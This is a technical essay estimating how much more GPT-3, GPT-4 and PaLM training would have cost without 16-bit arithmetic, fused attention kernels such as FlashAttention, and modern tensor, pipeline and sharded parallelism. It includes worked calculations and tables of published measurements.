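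The V100's peak is 15.7 TFLOP/s in FP32 and 125 in 16-bit arithmetic. GPT-3's actual speed was therefore already above anything the chip can do in FP32, and even perfect 32-bit software would have taken 1.6 times as long. Real software would not have been perfect, but it would have come much closer to the 32-bit peak than to the 16-bit one. In FP32, a program on the V100 needs only about 17 operations per byte to reach the peak, nearly as few as on the P100, where the original large Transformer reached 63% to 72% of the FP32 peak. If GPT-3 had reached 60% to 70% on V100s, the penalty would have been:

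- At 60% of peak: 0.60 × 15.7 = 9.4 TFLOP/s, and 24.6 ÷ 9.4 = 2.6
- At 70% of peak: 0.70 × 15.7 = 11.0 TFLOP/s, and 24.6 ÷ 11.0 = 2.2

The run would have needed 7.9 to 9.3 million GPU-hours instead of 3.55 million. At $1.50 per GPU-hour, that is $12 million to $14 million instead of $5.3 million.

The true penalty is probably at the upper end of this range or slightly above it. If MFU were 54%, as in Ott and colleagues' 32-bit run, the penalty would be 2.9. Recomputing all activations also lowers MFU, because only 6 of every 8 operations count toward it. An MFU of 70% would then require running the chip at 93% of its peak, which is hardly realistic. If the chip ran at 70% to 80% of its peak, MFU would be 53% to 60% and the penalty 2.6 to 3.0.

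The penalty also depends on how efficient the rest of OpenAI's software was. If GPT-3 had reached 50% MFU in 16-bit arithmetic, training it in 32-bit arithmetic would have cost about 6 times as much. Low precision saves more when the other software keeps the Tensor Cores busier, so the savings factor from one training run can't be applied to another.

### GPT-4 and the A100's accelerated 32-bit mode

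NVIDIA lists the A100's FP32 peak at 19.5 TFLOP/s, only a quarter more than the V100's, while its 16-bit peak is 312. GPT-4 also probably used a larger share of its chips' 16-bit peak than GPT-3 did. Both differences increase the penalty. With the lowest estimate of GPT-4's MFU, 32%, the calculation is:

- Actual speed: 0.32 × 312 = 100 TFLOP/s
- FP32 speed at 60% to 70% of peak: 11.7 to 13.7 TFLOP/s
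- Penalty: 7.3 to 8.5

If the MFU was 44%, each GPU ran at 137 TFLOP/s, and FP32 training would be 10 to 12 times slower. The cost of the FP32 run doesn't depend on the disputed MFU. At GPT-4's training compute of 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the run would take 440 to 510 million GPU-hours, or 24 to 28 months on 25,000 A100s, and would cost $610 million to $710 million at $1.40 per GPU-hour.

But a developer running an old 32-bit program on an A100 could have paid less, because the chip has an accelerated 32-bit mode called TF32. It rounds 32-bit numbers to 10 fraction bits just before a matrix multiplication and adds the products in FP32. Everything in memory stays in 32 bits. According to NVIDIA, dozens of models trained as accurately with TF32 as without it. In an example from the documentation for PyTorch, a widely used neural network library, one large matrix multiplication took 0.016 seconds in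 TF32 and 0.11 seconds in full FP32.

NVIDIA also timed whole training runs. BERT took 24 days in FP32 on eight V100s and 5 days in TF32 on eight A100s, with no changes to the program. That is a speedup of 4.8 times, about half of the tenfold difference between the V100's peak FP32 speed and the A100's peak TF32 speed. Across 23 networks, the average speedup was 2.6 times.

In NVIDIA's measurements, moving from TF32 to 16-bit numbers speeds up training by a further factor of up to about 2, because 16-bit numbers double the peak arithmetic rate and halve the memory traffic. If TF32 counts as 32-bit training, doing without 16-bit numbers would therefore slow GPT-4's training by a factor of about 2 at most, which would raise its rental cost to between $120 million and $170 million.

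According to NVIDIA, TF32 became the default in PyTorch 1.7 and in version 2.4 of TensorFlow, Google's library. PyTorch's default has since changed. TF32 is now off for matrix multiplications and on for convolutions, an operation common in image models, according to PyTorch's *Numerical accuracy* (2026). A benchmark labelled "FP32 on A100" can therefore refer to either of two speeds that differ by a factor of up to 8, depending on the software version and settings.

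### What 32-bit training means on a TPU

Google trained PaLM on TPU v4 chips, whose matrix units multiply BF16 numbers and add the products in 32 bits. The chips have no separate circuit for multiplying 32-bit matrices, but they can still run a 32-bit program in one of two ways.

By default, the software rounds 32-bit inputs to BF16 before multiplying them. The arithmetic then takes as long as in BF16 training, but the stored numbers take up twice as much memory. PaLM's hardware utilization was 57.8%, so roughly 58% of the time went into arithmetic and 42% into everything else. The run takes no longer if that 42% stays the same, and 1.4 times as long if all of it doubles.

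The alternative is to build 32-bit precision out of several BF16 multiplications. Counting the leading 1 that floating-point formats leave out, an FP32 number has 24 significant bits and a BF16 number has 8. Three BF16 numbers can therefore add up to one FP32 number. Multiplying two such sums gives nine products, and dropping the three smallest leaves six. A cheaper version splits each number into two parts and keeps three products, for about 16 significant bits. Applying the same division of PaLM's time gives:

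- Three products: 3 × 0.58 + 0.42 = 2.2, or 2.6 if the other work doubles
- Six products: 6 × 0.58 + 0.42 = 3.9, or 4.3 if the other work doubles

These are rough estimates, since the two kinds of work can overlap. Google would have had little reason to train without low-precision arithmetic even in 2017, because its TPU v2 from that year already multiplied in BF16. Patterson and colleagues measured the original large Transformer at 28.8 TFLOP/s on a TPU v2, against 6.7 on a P100. Since Google already had low-precision hardware, a penalty near 1 is the fairest figure for PaLM.

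| | With the chip's automatic rounding | In full 32-bit precision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (V100) | not available | 2.2 to 2.6, perhaps 3 |
| PaLM (TPU v4) | 1 to 1.4 | 2.2 to 4.3 |
| GPT-4 (A100) | up to about 2 | 7 to 12 |

### Memory in 32-bit training

It would be natural to expect 32-bit training to need twice as much memory. For the weights, gradients and optimizer data, it needs the same amount:

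| Bytes per parameter | 32-bit | Mixed precision |
|---|---|---|
| Weight used in the arithmetic | 4 | 2 |
| Gradient | 4 | 2 |
| Master copy of the weight | none needed | 4 |
| Momentum | 4 | 4 |
| Variance | 4 | 4 |
| **Total** | **16** | **16** |

The mixed-precision column uses the byte count from Rajbhandari and colleagues, which *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses. Per parameter, mixed precision stores the weight and the gradient in 2 fewer bytes each, but adds a 4-byte master copy of the weight. GPT-3 therefore needs 2,800 GB with either method, so 32-bit training would not have required more GPUs just to hold the model.

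Activations take about twice as much memory in 32 bits as in 16. For GPT-3, storing only the input to each layer takes about 10 GB per sequence instead of 5. Storing all the activations takes about 500 GB instead of 275, slightly less than double because a few items need only one byte in either format. Narang and colleagues found that mixed precision roughly halved total memory, but activations took most of the memory in their models, which were much smaller than GPT-3.

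Saving memory can also speed up training somewhat, because each GPU can process more text at once. Ott and colleagues raised the limit from 3,500 to 5,000 tokens per GPU and gained another 5% in speed.

### Hardware or software

Most of the V100's gain from low precision requires both hardware (low-precision multiplication units) and software (loss scaling and the master copy). A developer who has no way to train in 16 bits can use only the V100's FP32 peak, which is 1.5 times the P100's. Mixed-precision software could at most double the speed of arithmetic on a P100, which has no Tensor Cores and does FP16 arithmetic at twice its FP32 rate. Narang and colleagues used FP16 only for storage on the still older Maxwell GPUs that ran their speech models.

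Ott and colleagues list Google's 2017 run at about 25,000 tokens per second on eight P100s. Their own 32-bit program processed 54,000 on eight V100s, and 143,000 after they switched it to mixed precision. The first increase, a factor of 2.2, came mostly from the newer chips, though the program was different too. The second, a factor of 2.6, came from a software change that would have helped much less on any earlier GPU.

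That 2.6-fold gain can't be divided uniquely between Tensor Cores and loss scaling, because removing either can lose most of it. A same-run comparison keeps the chips fixed, so the whole gain counts as software progress. In a chart of 16-bit peak speeds over time, the same gain counts as hardware progress, so multiplying the two trends together would count it twice.

The hardware for low-precision training was harder to replace than the software. Loss scaling, the software technique, consists of a multiplication and a division. Narang and colleagues, several of whom worked at NVIDIA, published it two months after the company's August 2017 description of the V100, when NVIDIA was still adding Tensor Core support to popular training libraries. Enabling it now takes one configuration change or a few lines of code, according to *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025). NVIDIA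 reports that the later A100 runs BF16 as fast as FP16, so developers using that chip don't need loss scaling to get the full 16-bit speed.

### Training in 8 and 4 bits

Chip makers have since added support for even lower-precision arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100 has twice the peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic (FP8) as in 16-bit, but this gain also depends on software. In SemiAnalysis's tests of a GPT-3-sized model, a year of software updates cut the projected cost of FP8 training by about a quarter on the same chips.

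Four-bit training depends much more on software than 16-bit training did. An FP4 number has only eight possible sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. One scaling factor for the whole loss is far too crude for so few sizes, so the software gives each small block of numbers its own scale. NVIDIA's NVFP4 format uses blocks of 16, and the MXFP4 format uses blocks of 32. Programs also often round gradients at random. A value of 2.25 becomes 3 a quarter of the time and 2 otherwise, which keeps the average correct. Finding the scales and packing the numbers takes extra time, which can cancel the time saved by faster multiplication.

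Hu (2026), in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, measured how much of the gain survives. Hu trained an 8-billion-parameter model of the Llama 3 type on 160 billion tokens, using NVIDIA's GB200 chips:

| Format and software | Tokens per second per GPU | Speed relative to BF16 | Final training loss relative to BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,812 | 1 | baseline |
| NVFP4, NVIDIA's library | 27,622 | 1.5 | 1.3% higher |
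| NVFP4, Hu's fused kernels | 32,491 | 1.7 | 2.7% higher |
| MXFP4, Hu's fused kernels | 37,877 | 2.0 | 6.5% higher |
| MXFP4, the same with outlier mixing | 37,247 | 2.0 | 2.1% higher |

The GB200's FP4 peak is four times its BF16 peak, so even the fastest run achieved only about half of the theoretical speedup, compared with about a third in Ott and colleagues' test on the V100. Software accounts for a good part of the FP4 gain. Hu's fused kernels ran NVFP4 18% faster than NVIDIA's library on the same type of chip, although they also processed larger batches on each GPU, which may explain some of the difference. Outlier mixing, which spreads unusually large values over a block before rounding, reduced speed by less than 2% and removed two thirds of the extra loss.

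Using FP4 did not save memory in Hu's runs, because the programs kept BF16 weights and 32-bit optimizer data and converted values to FP4 only for the multiplications. The BF16 run used 101 GiB per GPU, and the MXFP4 run with outlier mixing used 151 GiB, partly because of its larger batches.

The higher losses offset part of these speedups. In the scaling law of Kaplan and colleagues, loss is inversely proportional to training compute raised to the power of 0.05. Under this law, making up for a 2.1% higher loss takes about 1.5 times the compute, which would reduce a speedup of 2 times to about 1.3 times. The speedup from NVIDIA's library would fall from 1.5 times to about 1.1 times.

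Other measurements from the same runs are less discouraging. On separate validation text, the MXFP4 model with outlier mixing had a 0.3% lower loss than the BF16 model. It also did better on three of four standard tests. On the fourth, a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, it scored 25.5% and the BF16 model scored 28.6%, where guessing would give 25%. Hu trained each version only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

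## Training without fused kernels

Training GPT-3 without fused kernels, which combine several operations into one GPU program, would probably have cost roughly 3% to 6% more. That estimate covers the simpler fused kernels that existed in 2020. The best-known one, FlashAttention, appeared in May 2022, after OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and Google had trained PaLM, so removing it changes neither cost. Fusion matters much more for models that train on long texts, which may include GPT-4.

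### Operations that wait on memory

On a V100, a 16-bit computation is memory-bound, meaning limited by data traffic rather than arithmetic, if it does fewer than about 140 operations per byte moved. Most of GPT-3's work is far above this threshold. For example, multiplying the activations of 2,048 tokens by a square weight matrix of width 12,288 takes about 1,500 operations per byte.

Attention is less efficient. Each attention head computes three lists of numbers for every token, called a query, a key and a value. In GPT-3, each list has 128 numbers. The head then works in three steps:

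1. It multiplies every query by every key, which gives a score for each pair of tokens.
2. It applies a function called softmax to each row of scores, turning them into positive weights that add up to 1.
3. It uses these weights to average the values.

A standard program runs a separate kernel for each step and writes the full matrix of scores or weights to main memory in between. Step 1 does 256 operations and writes two bytes for each score, or 128 operations per byte, which is slightly too few to keep the V100 fully busy. Softmax does about five operations per score but reads two bytes and writes two, which is only about one operation per byte. Masking, which hides later tokens from earlier ones, may read and write the whole matrix again.

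GPUs also have a small amount of much faster memory next to their arithmetic circuits. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) gives the A100's memory bandwidth as 1.5 to 2.0 trillion bytes per second for main memory and about 19 trillion for on-chip memory. But each of the chip's 108 processors has only 192 KB of on-chip memory, and the matrix of attention scores for one GPT-3 head takes 8.4 MB. Processing the matrix in smaller pieces is difficult because every softmax weight depends on all the scores in its row.

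### How FlashAttention works

FlashAttention solves this problem with a running softmax, and never writes the attention matrix to main memory. In the order that later versions use, the kernel works as follows:

1. It loads a block of queries, typically 64 or 128, into on-chip memory.
2. It loads a block of keys and values and computes a small tile of scores.
3. For each query, it updates the largest score so far and the sum of the exponentials so far.
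4. It adds the tile's contribution to a partial output, discards the tile and loads the next block of keys and values.
5. After the last block, it divides the output by the final sum and writes the result to main memory.

Step 3 works because the kernel can correct earlier results when it finds a larger score. Softmax programs subtract the largest score in a row before taking exponentials, to keep the exponentials from becoming too large to represent. Suppose a row has the scores 2, 1, 4 and 3, in two blocks of two. The first block has a maximum of 2 and a sum of 1 + e⁻¹ = 1.368. The second has a maximum of 4, so the kernel multiplies the old sum by e²⁻⁴ = 0.135, which gives 0.185, and adds the new block's sum of 1.368. The total of 1.553 is the same as processing all four scores at once would give. The kernel rescales the partial output by the same factor, so the final result is exact apart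 from rounding.

The backward pass uses the attention weights again. A standard program stores them during the forward pass, while FlashAttention stores only one or two numbers per row and recomputes each tile from the queries and keys. This saves memory and, unlike most recomputation, also saves time, because repeating the arithmetic is faster than reading the stored weights back from memory.

Dao and colleagues compared FlashAttention, a fused kernel, with the standard program on one attention layer of GPT-2 medium, using an A100 and 1,024 tokens per sequence. FlashAttention did 13% more arithmetic, but it cut main-memory traffic from 40.3 GB to 4.4 GB and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. An A100 needs at least 20 milliseconds to move 40.3 GB, so memory traffic accounts for at least about half of the standard program's running time.

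FlashAttention saves less memory traffic when the attention heads are wider. Standard attention's traffic grows with the square of the sequence length. FlashAttention's traffic is roughly that square multiplied by d² ÷ M, where d is the head width and M is the number of values that fit in on-chip memory, so doubling the head width quadruples FlashAttention's traffic. Dao and colleagues measured smaller speedups with heads of width 128, GPT-3's width, than with heads of width 64.

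### Speedups and their baselines

The speedup for a whole training run depends heavily on the program that FlashAttention replaces. Dao and colleagues trained these models on eight A100s:

| Model | Baseline software | Baseline time | With FlashAttention | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | NVIDIA's record-setting benchmark code | 20.0 minutes | 17.4 minutes | 1.15 |
| GPT-2 small | Hugging Face | 9.5 days | 2.7 days | 3.5 |
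| GPT-2 small | Megatron-LM | 4.7 days | 2.7 days | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 medium | Hugging Face | 21.0 days | 6.9 days | 3.0 |
| GPT-2 medium | Megatron-LM | 11.5 days | 6.9 days | 1.7 |

Hugging Face's library is general-purpose, while Megatron-LM is NVIDIA's software for training large transformers and already fused some operations. The gain for BERT is smallest because nearly all benchmark entries for that model on NVIDIA GPUs already used a fused attention kernel. That kernel handled sequences of up to 512 tokens and still stored the attention matrix for the backward pass. At 512 tokens, FlashAttention ran only 5% faster than this kernel.

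*FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) improved how the kernel divides work within a GPU, raising its speed from 25–40% of the A100's peak to 50–73%. The new version does fewer operations outside matrix multiplication, because each of these takes the A100 16 times as long as an operation in its matrix units. It also splits long sequences across more of the chip's processors, so fewer sit idle when the batch is small.

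Newer chips have shifted the bottleneck again. FlashAttention-3 targeted NVIDIA's H100, and *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues) redesigned the kernel for the later B200. According to a post on *FlashAttention-4*, the B200 multiplies 16-bit matrices 2.25 times as fast as the H100 but has the same on-chip memory bandwidth and the same number of units for computing exponentials. Softmax can therefore delay the matrix units even when no data goes to main memory. The kernel in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) was another 7.3% faster on average than FlashAttention-4. With the masking that language models use, its backward pass was 8.0% faster and its forward pass 1.5% slower.

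### What the three training runs could have used

The original FlashAttention did not support the V100s that GPT-3 was trained on, so GPT-3 could not have used it even if it had come out earlier. But simpler fused kernels were available. Megatron-LM had combined masking with softmax since 2019, and compilers such as Google's XLA fuse many simple operations automatically. XLA compiles programs for TPUs, including PaLM's.

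In 2019, OpenAI also published its own kernels for sparse attention, which skips many pairs of tokens. In Dao and colleagues' benchmark at 2,048 tokens, these kernels took 13.3 milliseconds, compared with 17.5 for standard attention in PyTorch. OpenAI has not disclosed which kernels it used for GPT-3.

The dates don't show whether GPT-4 was trained with FlashAttention. Its training reportedly took 90 to 100 days and ended in August 2022, so it began around when FlashAttention came out. OpenAI could also have switched to FlashAttention during the run, since it computes the same function as standard attention. OpenAI's public repository for Triton, a language for writing GPU programs, included a version of FlashAttention by July 2023, but this is weak evidence about the run because GPT-4's training had ended almost a year earlier.

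### Attention's share of GPT-3's training

Comparing tokens takes about 12 × layers × width × context operations per token, including the backward pass. For GPT-3, with 96 layers and a context of 2,048 tokens, this is a small part of the work:

- Attention: 12 × 96 × 12,288 × 2,048 = 2.9 × 10¹⁰ operations per token
- Everything else: 6 × 1.75 × 10¹¹ = 1.05 × 10¹² operations per token
- Ratio: 2.8%

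This is slightly more than the 2% from the textbook rule given earlier, because that rule is for models with three weight matrices in the feedforward part, and GPT-3 has two.

The true share is probably lower. Brown and colleagues say that GPT-3 alternated between ordinary and sparse attention layers. If the sparse layers had needed no attention arithmetic, the ratio would be 1.4%. The formula also counts pairs of tokens that masking discards, and a kernel that skips them does about half the attention arithmetic.

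In 16-bit numbers, the attention matrices of one ordinary GPT-3 layer take 96 × 2,048² × 2 bytes, or 0.8 GB, per sequence. Across 96 layers that is 77 GB, more than twice the memory of a 32 GB V100. Activation recomputation avoids storing them all at once, so GPT-3 did not need FlashAttention to fit in memory.

Moving these matrices would not have taken long either. In the GPT-2 test, standard attention moved about 38 bytes per score. At that rate, GPT-3 would move about 1.5 trillion bytes per sequence, which would take a V100 about 1.6 seconds. Training on one sequence took 87 GPU-seconds at the speed OpenAI measured, so this traffic would account for about 2% of the time. Attention's memory traffic and arithmetic together would account for roughly 5%.

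Amdahl's law gives the overall gain from speeding up one part of a program:

**total speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − p + p ÷ k)**

Here p is the share of the original time spent on the part being sped up, and k is how many times faster that part becomes. If attention takes 5% of the time and becomes three times as fast, the whole run becomes 1 ÷ (0.95 + 0.017) = 1.03 times as fast. Even if attention then took no time, the run would be only 1.05 times as fast. If attention originally took 10%, a threefold speedup would make the run 1.07 times as fast.

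### Longer contexts

Attention's share grows in proportion to the context length, and the size of its matrix grows with the square. For a model with GPT-3's layers and width, and ordinary attention throughout:

| Context (tokens) | Attention operations relative to all others | Attention matrix per layer and sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 3% | 0.8 GB |
| 8,192 | 11% | 13 GB |
| 32,768 | 44% | 206 GB |
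| 131,072 | 177% | 3,300 GB |

At 32,768 tokens, one layer's attention matrix would fill more than two 80 GB A100s, so recomputing activations layer by layer no longer helps. Processing a few heads at a time would solve the memory problem but would not reduce the amount of data moved to and from GPU memory. A kernel that never stores the matrix is close to indispensable at this length.

In small models, attention slows training at much shorter context lengths. Dao trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on eight A100s. Without FlashAttention, increasing the context from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens cut the training speed from 142 to 72 TFLOP/s per GPU. With FlashAttention-2, the same change raised it from 196 to 220. The model is a sixth as wide as GPT-3, so attention makes up a much larger share of its computation.

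Developers can also use the saved time to train a better model. Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 small with a context of 4,096 tokens in 3.6 days, while training it with Megatron-LM took 4.7 days with a context of 1,024 tokens. The longer context lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 18.2 to 17.5. A same-run comparison doesn't measure this benefit because it keeps the context length fixed.

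### Tests on larger models

Hagemann and colleagues compared attention kernels on a 13-billion-parameter model of the Llama type. They used 64 A100s for the shorter context and 128 for the longer one, and chose the best way of splitting the model for each kernel. The table shows the MFU they reached:

| Software | 2,048 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PyTorch attention | 37.9% | 21.1% |
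| Megatron-LM's fused softmax | 43.1% | did not run |
| FlashAttention-2 | 55.5% | 49.9% |
| FlashAttention-2 and fused normalization | 70.5% | 59.4% |

At a sequence length of 2,048 tokens, training ran 1.47 times as fast with FlashAttention-2 as with standard attention, although attention accounts for only about 6% of this model's operations. With the model split the same way for both kernels, FlashAttention-2 raised MFU from 37.9% to 47.2%, a speedup of 1.25. The remaining factor of 1.18 came from splitting the model across fewer GPUs, which was possible because FlashAttention-2 uses less memory.

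Fused normalization, which rescales each token's activations in one kernel, also raised MFU both directly and indirectly. MFU rose from 55.5% to 60.3% with the model split across GPUs in the same way, and to 70.5% once each GPU could hold the whole model. These indirect gains overlap with the gains from better model parallelism.

Megatron-LM's fused softmax is the best guide to how much slower GPT-3's training would have been without fusion, because it is the kind of kernel that was available in 2020. It made the 13-billion-parameter model 14% faster than standard attention with the same split. GPT-3 is 2.4 times as wide and has heads of the same width, so attention takes a smaller share of its time and the gain falls to about 6%. GPT-3's V100s also did arithmetic about a fifth as fast as the A100s in this test, but their memory was about half as fast. Waiting for memory therefore took a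 smaller share of the time, which roughly halves the gain again, to 3%. At GPT-3's rental cost of $5.3 million, a 3% to 6% slowdown would have added $160,000 to $320,000.

The same method gives a rough upper estimate for GPT-4. At 8,192 tokens, the first version of FlashAttention trained Hagemann and colleagues' model 1.7 times as fast as standard attention with the same split and full recomputation. For a model as wide as GPT-3, the speedup falls to about 1.3 times. GPT-4's training would therefore have cost about 30% more without FlashAttention if OpenAI used the kernel, trained on sequences of that length throughout and chose a similar width. It is not publicly known whether any of these conditions held, and if OpenAI didn't use FlashAttention, there is no added cost.

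### Fusion gains in 2026

Recent measurements still show gains from fusion, though usually mixed with gains from other changes. Hu's fastest four-bit setup trained 37% faster than NVIDIA's library, but it used a different four-bit format as well as more extensive fusion. *ATTUNE* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to tune training software at Amazon. The agent made NVIDIA's published setup for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model 26% faster on 64 H100s by switching to FlashAttention-3 and no longer splitting each sequence across GPUs. The paper does not report how much of the gain came from FlashAttention-3 alone.

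Fusing more operations is not always worthwhile. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues tried one very large kernel for the mixture-of-experts part of their models and decided not to adopt it (*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, 2026).

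## Training without modern model parallelism

GPT-3's weights, gradients and optimizer data take up 2.8 TB, so storing them requires at least 88 V100s with 32 GB each. Data parallelism needs a full copy on every chip, so it can't train GPT-3 on any number of V100s.

Without modern ways to split a model across GPUs, the cost depends on the workaround. The crudest keeps only one of the 88 GPUs busy at a time and costs up to 88 times as much as the real run. Streaming the weights from a server's main memory costs about 1.3 to 2.2 times as much, but takes at least two years. A developer could also train a model that fits on one GPU until it predicts text as well as GPT-3. This takes about 17 times the compute according to one version of the standard formula, and is impossible according to another.

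### The limits of data parallelism

At 16 bytes per parameter, 32 GB of memory would hold 2 billion parameters, but activations and temporary data lower the real limit. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019) used a model with 1.2 billion parameters for its tests on a single V100. In 2020, Microsoft put the limit for ordinary PyTorch at 1.3 billion.

88 GPUs is a minimum, because GPT-3's 96 layers don't divide evenly among them. Each layer has 1.8 billion parameters and takes up 29 GB, so a V100 has room for one layer and little else. A developer who puts whole layers on GPUs needs at least 96 of them. *ZeRO-Infinity* (2021), a paper on training with memory outside the GPU, counts 20 bytes per parameter instead of 16 because it includes a 32-bit copy of the gradients. That raises the minimum from 88 V100s to 110.

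Batch size would also limit data parallelism, even on chips with unlimited memory. Brown and colleagues trained GPT-3 with batches of 3.2 million tokens, or about 1,560 sequences of 2,048 tokens each. Every GPU needs at least one sequence, so no more than about 1,560 GPUs can share the work. At the speed OpenAI reported, 1,560 GPUs would need about three months, compared with two weeks for 10,000 GPUs. Larger batches would keep more GPUs busy, but *Layered gradient accumulation and modular pipeline parallelism* (Lamy-Poirier, 2021) explains that beyond a critical batch size, adding sequences no longer reduces the number of steps a model needs.

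### How newer software splits a model

Tensor parallelism splits each layer across several GPUs. The feedforward part of a layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a simple function to each result and multiplies by a second matrix. Shoeybi and colleagues gave each GPU some columns of the first matrix, so it can compute its share of the intermediate results and apply the function to them without exchanging data. Each GPU also holds the matching rows of the second matrix and multiplies its share by them to get a partial sum. The GPUs then add up their partial sums in a single exchange. Attention is easier to split because each GPU can take some of the heads.

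Every layer needs two of these exchanges in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. If eight GPUs share GPT-3's layers, each sends about 350 MB per layer for a single sequence, or 34 GB for all 96 layers. Moving this much data requires very fast links. In Shoeybi and colleagues' cluster, GPUs in the same server exchanged data at 300 GB/s, while the 16 GPUs in each server shared 100 GB/s of bandwidth to other servers. Within one server, an 8.3-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs reached 77% of the speed that perfect scaling from one GPU would give.

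But a 16-GPU server has room for only about 16 billion parameters. When Rajbhandari and colleagues spread a 40-billion-parameter model over two such servers, speed fell to about 5 TFLOP/s per GPU. GPT-3 needs at least six servers, and even at that speed it would have cost five times as much as it did.

Pipeline parallelism gives each GPU a block of consecutive layers, called a stage. Only the activations at the boundary between two stages have to move, which for GPT-3 means 50 MB per sequence in each direction, so slow links are much less of a problem. In *GPipe*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2018) tested a Transformer on P100 GPUs without fast direct links, and it ran 3.3 times as fast on eight GPUs as on two.

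The drawback is idle time, which GPipe reduces by cutting each batch into micro-batches that different stages process at the same time. GPipe also stores each stage's input for every micro-batch until the backward pass. For GPT-3's whole batch, these inputs would take up 79 GB on every GPU. A later schedule starts each backward pass as early as possible, so a GPU never stores more inputs than there are stages. With 88 stages, they take up at most 4.4 GB.

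Sharding keeps data parallelism but removes the duplicate copies. Rajbhandari and colleagues' ZeRO software can shard the optimizer data alone, which cuts memory to about a quarter when there are many GPUs, or the gradients as well, which cuts it to about an eighth. Either way, every GPU still holds all 350 GB of GPT-3's weights. Only the full version, which also shards the weights, solves the memory problem by itself. Each GPU collects a layer's weights from the others just before using them and discards them afterwards. On 1,024 GPUs, each would store only 2.7 GB of GPT-3's weights, gradients and optimizer data, but the GPUs would exchange 50% more data than in ordinary data parallelism.

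### A trillion parameters on 3,072 GPUs

Large runs combine several of these methods. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021) used tensor parallelism inside each eight-GPU server, pipeline parallelism across servers and data parallelism across copies of the model. Its trillion-parameter run used 3,072 A100s for six copies of the model, each with 64 pipeline stages of eight GPUs. Throughput was 163 TFLOP/s per GPU, or 52% of peak. That figure includes the work of recomputing activations, which MFU excludes, so MFU was about 39%.

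NVIDIA's *Scaling Language Model Training to a Trillion Parameters Using Megatron* reports a speed test in which the models ran for only a few hundred steps. It estimates that a full run on 450 billion tokens would take 84 days.

They also compared their combination with full sharding, using a model of GPT-3's size and a fixed batch of 1,536 sequences:

| A100s | Sharding alone | Tensor, pipeline and data parallelism |
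|---|---|---|
| 384 | 144 TFLOP/s per GPU, 90 days | 153 TFLOP/s per GPU, 84 days |
| 768 | 88 TFLOP/s per GPU, 74 days | 149 TFLOP/s per GPU, 43 days |
| 1,536 | 44 TFLOP/s per GPU, 74 days | 141 TFLOP/s per GPU, 23 days |

Sharding is almost as fast when each GPU has four sequences to work on. With only one or two, the arithmetic takes less time than exchanging the weights, and going from 768 to 1,536 GPUs saves no time. When Narayanan and colleagues tested tensor and pipeline parallelism together, a poor choice of how many GPUs to use for each could halve the speed, even with fast links.

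OpenAI's software for GPT-3 probably ran V100s well below the speed they could reach. In September 2020, Microsoft reported running a model with 180 billion parameters on 800 V100s at up to 49 TFLOP/s per GPU. That is twice OpenAI's 24.6 TFLOP/s, or 1.5 times if Microsoft's figure includes recomputation.

Narayanan and colleagues also found that kernel fusion, which combines simple operations, sped up a model of GPT-3's size by 19%, from 113 to 135 TFLOP/s per GPU. The 3% to 6% gain estimated earlier for GPT-3 covered only attention, while this test also fused operations in the rest of each layer. Fusion saved about 4 GPU-seconds per sequence on A100s. It would save about 9 on V100s, which have a little less than half the memory bandwidth. GPT-3 needed 87 GPU-seconds per sequence on V100s, so if OpenAI's software included all these fusions, losing them would have made training about 10% more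 expensive.

### One GPU working at a time

*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024) explains that if each batch passes through the 88 GPUs without being split into smaller batches, only one GPU works at a time. The run would then take 312 million GPU-hours, 88 times as many as the actual run, and cost about $470 million at $1.50 per GPU-hour. Even with 10,000 GPUs, enough for 113 copies of the model, it would take 3.6 years.

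The factor of 88 is an upper limit because it assumes the one busy GPU runs no faster than OpenAI's GPUs did, although that GPU would spend less time exchanging data. *ZeRO-Infinity* reports 62 to 78 TFLOP/s per GPU, including recomputation, on a single V100 server with no traffic to memory outside the GPUs. At 70 TFLOP/s, of which about 52 would be useful work, the run would cost about 41 times as much as the real one.

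Micro-batches remove most of this loss. Suppose a pipeline has p stages and the batch has m micro-batches. Each stage needs m time slots for its work, and the last stage starts p − 1 slots after the first, so the whole batch takes m + p − 1 slots. The idle share is:

**idle fraction = (p − 1) ÷ (m + p − 1)**

With p stages and m micro-batches, the cost rises by a factor of (m + p − 1) ÷ m. For 88 stages, that factor is 88 with one micro-batch and about 1.25 with 352 micro-batches, four times the number of stages.

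Measurements broadly agree with the formula. Huang and colleagues ran a Transformer on eight of Google's TPU chips, and it was 4.8 times as fast with 32 micro-batches as with one. The formula gives 6.6 times. Microsoft reports that pipelines reach 81% efficiency with four times as many micro-batches as stages, and 90% with eight times as many. The formula gives about 80% and 89%.

For GPT-3, the number of micro-batches depends on how many copies of the model share the batch. With one sequence per micro-batch and 88 GPUs per copy, the results are:

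| GPUs | Copies of the model | Micro-batches per copy | Idle share | Cost relative to the real run | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 1 | 1,562 | 5% | 1.06 | 4.9 years |
| 880 | 10 | 156 | 36% | 1.6 | 8.6 months |
| 9,944 | 113 | 14 | 86% | 7.2 | 3.5 months |

The developer therefore has to choose between a cheap run on 880 GPUs, which would cost about $8 million, and a fast one on 9,944 GPUs, which would cost about $38 million. Tensor parallelism eases this trade-off by shortening the pipeline. If eight GPUs share each layer, 96 GPUs form a pipeline of only 12 stages. With about 10,000 GPUs, each copy then has 15 micro-batches, and the cost factor falls from 7.2 to 1.7.

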